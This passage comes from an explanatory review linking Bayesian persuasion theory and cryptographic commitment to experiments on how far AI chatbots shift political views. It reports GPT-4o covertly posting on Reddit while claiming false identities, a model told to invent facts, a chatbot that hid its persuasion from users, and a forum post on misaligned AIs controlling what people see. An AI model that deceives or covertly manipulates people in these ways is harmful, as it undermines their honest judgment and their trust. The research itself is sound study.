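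where p_s is the probability of signal s, ν_s measures how uncertain the state remains after it, and d_s is the distance from the resulting belief to the nearest point where the receiver would change its action. The exact optimum often has d_s = 0, in which case the bound is useless. With the 55 percent test, the bound after 1,000 cases is 0.23, but the true shortfall is only about half a percentage point. Even after 100 cases, a judge who learns from experience convicts about 42 percent of defendants with this test. With the test that is optimal for an informed judge, she convicts only about 30 percent, because she underestimates its reliability about half the time. The bound also grows with the number of signals, so both sides gain from simple schemes.

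### Cryptography that binds the sender

All of this assumes that the sender uses the scheme it announced. Rubinstein's lying mechanic breaks that assumption, but a sender can also cheat while sending only messages that the scheme really produced. Suppose the prosecutor promises the standard test, which flags three in seven innocent defendants. When an innocent defendant's result is "innocent", the prosecutor throws it away and runs the test again. If he allows himself one repeat, the conviction rate rises from 60 to 77 percent, and a judge who trusts the test is then right only 53 percent of the time.

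In *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, Azar (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, considers a regulator who publishes the results of bank stress tests. Revealing everything may start a run on a weak bank, while revealing nothing removes the pressure on banks to behave well. The best disclosure rule may therefore be partly random, and the regulator may be tempted to suppress a result after seeing it. A certificate that each published result is valid doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover the results that the regulator withheld.

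Azar's solution hides the signal from the sender. The receiver gets the signal with a proof that it came from the announced rule, while the sender learns only the state and so can't discard unfavorable signals.

Azar proves that any protocol that does this has the same cryptographic power as secure two-party computation, which lets two parties compute something together while each learns only its own output. The proof connects the two through a simpler tool called random oblivious transfer, in which the sender holds two random strings and the receiver gets one of them. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other.

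Private persuasion can be used to build oblivious transfer. Suppose the state is a pair of random strings, and the scheme flips a coin and sends the receiver one of them, labeled with its position. The sender sees the state but not the signal, so it knows both strings but not which one the receiver has. This is random oblivious transfer, and cryptographers have long known that oblivious transfer is enough to build secure computation for any efficient task.

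A trusted mediator could implement the standard persuasion model by drawing the state, showing it to the sender, drawing the signal by the announced rule and showing the signal only to the receiver. Secure computation lets the sender and receiver do this themselves, without a mediator. If both follow the protocol, their expected payoffs differ only negligibly from those in the standard model.

The protocol relies on hardness because the sender could recover the hidden signal by solving the underlying mathematical problem, which might be related to factoring large numbers or finding patterns in high-dimensional lattices. Unlike the hardness of the sender's own problem, this hardness is available on demand, because the protocol's designers choose random instances too large for any known method to solve.

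The protocol prevents the prosecutor from running the test again or withholding a result because he dislikes it. But it can't check whether the state is true. If a bank has falsified its balance sheet, the protocol certifies a result based on false data, so Azar relies on auditors to verify the inputs. The sender can also refuse to continue once it has seen the state. Depositors would see the refusal and could treat it as bad news, but the protocol can't force disclosure.

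It also leaves the choice of scheme to the sender. The prosecutor can still commit to his optimal test, and the judge still gains nothing from it.

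## Is computation what limits AI systems in persuading people?

Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration policy has nothing like Azar's protocol to hold the chatbot to an announced rule, and usually doesn't know what rule it follows. The sender's optimum is an upper limit on persuasion only when receivers are Bayesian and know the scheme. With real people, a sender can exceed that optimum without any difficult computation, or fall far below it no matter how well it computes.

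### How people differ from Bayesian receivers

Receivers who don't know the sender's policy are usually easier to persuade. Suppose five facts favor a claim and five count against it, and each multiplies or divides the odds of the claim by 1.5. Someone who starts at 50 percent, hears only the five favorable facts and takes them for a fair sample ends at 88 percent. Someone who knew that the sender reports every favorable fact, and expected there to be five, would stay at 50 percent. The sender only has to identify which of the ten facts are favorable. But ignorance of the policy can also hurt the sender. If a judge suspects that a prosecutor makes up his test results and ignores them, the prosecutor gets no convictions instead of the 60 percent in the model.

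Mistakes in updating can also help or hurt the sender. The language models that Cheng and You's senders tried to persuade seemed not to discount one-sided arguments, and people probably don't discount them enough either, which helps the sender. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, balanced between left and right. Average agreement moved 9.4 points toward the assigned position on a scale of 0 to 100. If agreement ratings behave like beliefs, the average for Bayesians would not have moved.

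A sender's influence can fade as people forget, whereas a Bayesian's belief changes only when new information arrives. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed people again 5 to 10 months after a conversation with an AI system and found that a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

People also respond to how a message reaches them, which plays no role in the model. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same AI. Part of that gain may come from ordinary information, because a conversation can include more of it and address a person's own doubts.

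Trust can help an AI sender too. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought it came from an AI instead of a person. A receiver in the model cares only about how the sender chooses its messages. Trust can also work against a chatbot, since many people would rather believe a friend or a doctor.

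Finally, the model's receiver reads every message. Real people ignore most of what others send them, which lowers the sender's reach however well it chooses its words.

### What made chatbots more persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the person. The table shows how much these changes altered the average shift in agreement, in points on the same 100-point scale.

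| What changed | Effect on the average shift |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training | +3.5 |
| A reward model that picks each reply, with open-source models | +2.3 |
| A reward model that picks each reply, with commercial models | +0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of simply to persuade | +2.3 |
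| Information about the person | +0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a single message | +2.9 to +3.6 |

Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, made more difference than size. On the fitted line, doubling the average shift of 9.4 points would take about 800,000 times more computing power. Among commercial models, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable gain from size, and GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which they thought were considerably larger. More computation therefore helps somewhat, but far less than one would expect if a shortage of it were the main obstacle.

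The reward model is the closest thing here to a sender searching for its best message. It predicted from the conversation so far how much each possible reply would change the person's mind, and the system sent the best of at least 12 candidates. Adding the reward model to a small open-source model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised the average shift from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped commercial models much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

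Persuasive conversations differed from others most in how many checkable claims they contained. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation instead of the average 5.6. About 30 percent of those claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, since one model that was told to make up its information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

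Experiments with voters in real campaigns gave similar results. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Kamala Harris in 2024 and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points in 2025. Chatbots instructed not to use facts were far less persuasive.

A company in Wojtowicz's model has to find the right few facts, because an extra one can weaken its case. In these conversations, a sender did well by giving more facts, which takes knowledge and fast writing but no search through possible selections.

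### Ahead of the experts, but only at full speed

The 2026 experiments compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade didn't know whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

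Ordinary workers moved people 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, canvassers 6.9, tournament winners 7.2, debaters 8.3 and the AI systems about 13. After 43 of the debaters trained for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, they moved people 9.7 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues also made the AI write messages of roughly the debaters' length at the debaters' speed. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. So the AI had been ahead because it could say more, and there is no sign that it was better at choosing what to say in a given number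 of words, which is the task that the hardness theorems are about.

The reader's time probably limits that advantage. At 294 words per reply and 6.5 replies, the AI writes about 1,900 words in a conversation, which take roughly eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. Another doubling at that rate would add 2.6 more, but reading the messages alone would take about 16 minutes.

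It's hard to tell whether newer models have reached a plateau. The 13-point effect of the 2026 systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, is smaller than the 15.9 points predicted from the 2025 experiments for the best combination of older models and methods. But the two sets of experiments used different issues and control groups. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found clear differences among seven recent models in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, and all seven did better than standard campaign advertisements. In an October 2026 critique, Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that academic studies lag well behind the models, and that ethical limits may keep experiments from showing all that a model can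 do.

A sender usually wants people to act, and their attitudes are an imperfect guide to whether they will. In the last of the 2026 experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised them by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. Linch adds that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalize to larger gifts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, it also showed that effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations dense with information do less to move people to act.

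### Outside the survey

People in these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics with a stranger. The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

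Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. The small effect of hidden persuasion might mean that the policy seldom came up, or that arguments made in passing do little. Either way, the result weakens the idea that a sender can make up for small effects by repeating them over many ordinary conversations.

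Campaigns have trouble getting voters to reply to a chatbot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and finds almost none. One campaign that used chatbots to text with voters reported that only 1.7 percent of those it targeted replied. If everyone who replied had moved as much as the people in Kalla's open conversation, the campaign would have changed the minds of about 0.4 percent of the targeted voters. That could decide a very close race. Even a chatbot that convinced everyone who replied would have persuaded only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters, whatever its computing power, though a more capable one might get more replies by writing a better opening message.

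Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and findings about advertisements may not apply to conversations.

Campaign costs also suggest that the limit is attention. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. A chatbot's arguments cost almost nothing to produce, so most of the $48 to $75 probably goes to getting people to listen.

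Results are quite different where people ask to be argued with. Researchers in Zurich covertly posted replies written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. According to Linch, the model's accounts did about as well as the 98th percentile of human users. In an earlier test, OpenAI's contractors judged written arguments by the same model and placed it at about the 78th percentile. On Reddit the model also claimed false identities, such as that of a trauma counselor. A Bayesian who knew how the accounts were run would have given those claims no weight.

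### Learning from users

People who will listen come to a platform, so it doesn't have to find them, and it can test messages on them. Like the marketplace that couldn't see its customers' reviews, the platform has to learn from people's responses, which takes data.

To compare two versions of a message and detect a difference of 0.034 standard deviations, the size of Kalla's effect, a platform needs about 13,600 users per version by the usual statistical standards. A platform with 100 million users could run about 3,700 such comparisons at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* argues from this kind of advantage that persuasive ability has a lot of room to grow. Many strategies work only after someone has refined them for a specific kind of target, and a system with access to millions of conversations can do that where a human can't.

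The 2025 reward model was a small version of this, since it learned from 56,283 persuasive conversations. Its gain of 0.6 points for commercial models gives little reason to expect that platforms could become much more persuasive this way. Hackenburg and colleagues think this gain understates what the method could do, because the reward model could choose only among replies to the same instructions. Real platforms observe clicks and purchases but not beliefs that users never report, so they can learn to sell far more easily than they can learn to change those beliefs.

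Personal data has added little so far. The 0.4 points in the table come from giving the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. No single method of personalization added more than one point.

ChatGPT uses such data in another way. In CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users in five states with close Senate races asked their own accounts the same questions with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further toward the user's own party. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) repeats the audit with 167 users and gives a similar but less certain estimate of 0.08. The audits measured the content of the answers, not whether anyone changed their mind. A sender trying to convert users would want the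 opposite tilt, though a tilt toward users' existing views could make those views harder to change.

### Resistance or room to grow

Researchers who expect persuasion to stay limited mostly attribute the limits to the receiver. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news even if they use AI widely, and that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult. Simon considers it easy to be persuasive but hard to get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that there are hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. On this view, a sender that could solve every problem in the earlier sections would gain little.

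Resistance to persuasion varies with the subject. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes an experiment with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in which the model was best at changing financial decisions and worst at changing health decisions. The researchers thought safety training might explain part of this, because it made the model's health answers cautious and repetitive. If so, that part of the limit came from the developer, who could remove it.

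Those who expect persuasion to grow with capability usually have in mind something broader than a single chat. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, describes an AI that could target a person's allies and social media as well as the person, and so shape almost all the information that person sees. Kalla's experiment doesn't test this, because his chatbot argued about one policy while the participants still had their friends, their news and every other source that might contradict it. If attention is the bottleneck, it limits a system that already controls what people see much less than it limits a campaign sending text messages.

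Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest and also benefits the sender, and then show them the evidence. More computation helps directly, because it lets a system evaluate more options. Suppose that one option in ten is good for the user and, independently, one in ten is good for the sender. A system that can evaluate ten options has about a 10 percent chance of finding one that is good for both, while a system that can evaluate 500 almost always finds one. The work grows only in proportion to the number of options, so computational hardness isn't an obstacle. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on what an AI could achieve, and thinks that for capable enough models even this bound is well above human level. The user gains too, although a system that finds several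 suitable options can still pick the one that benefits the sender most.
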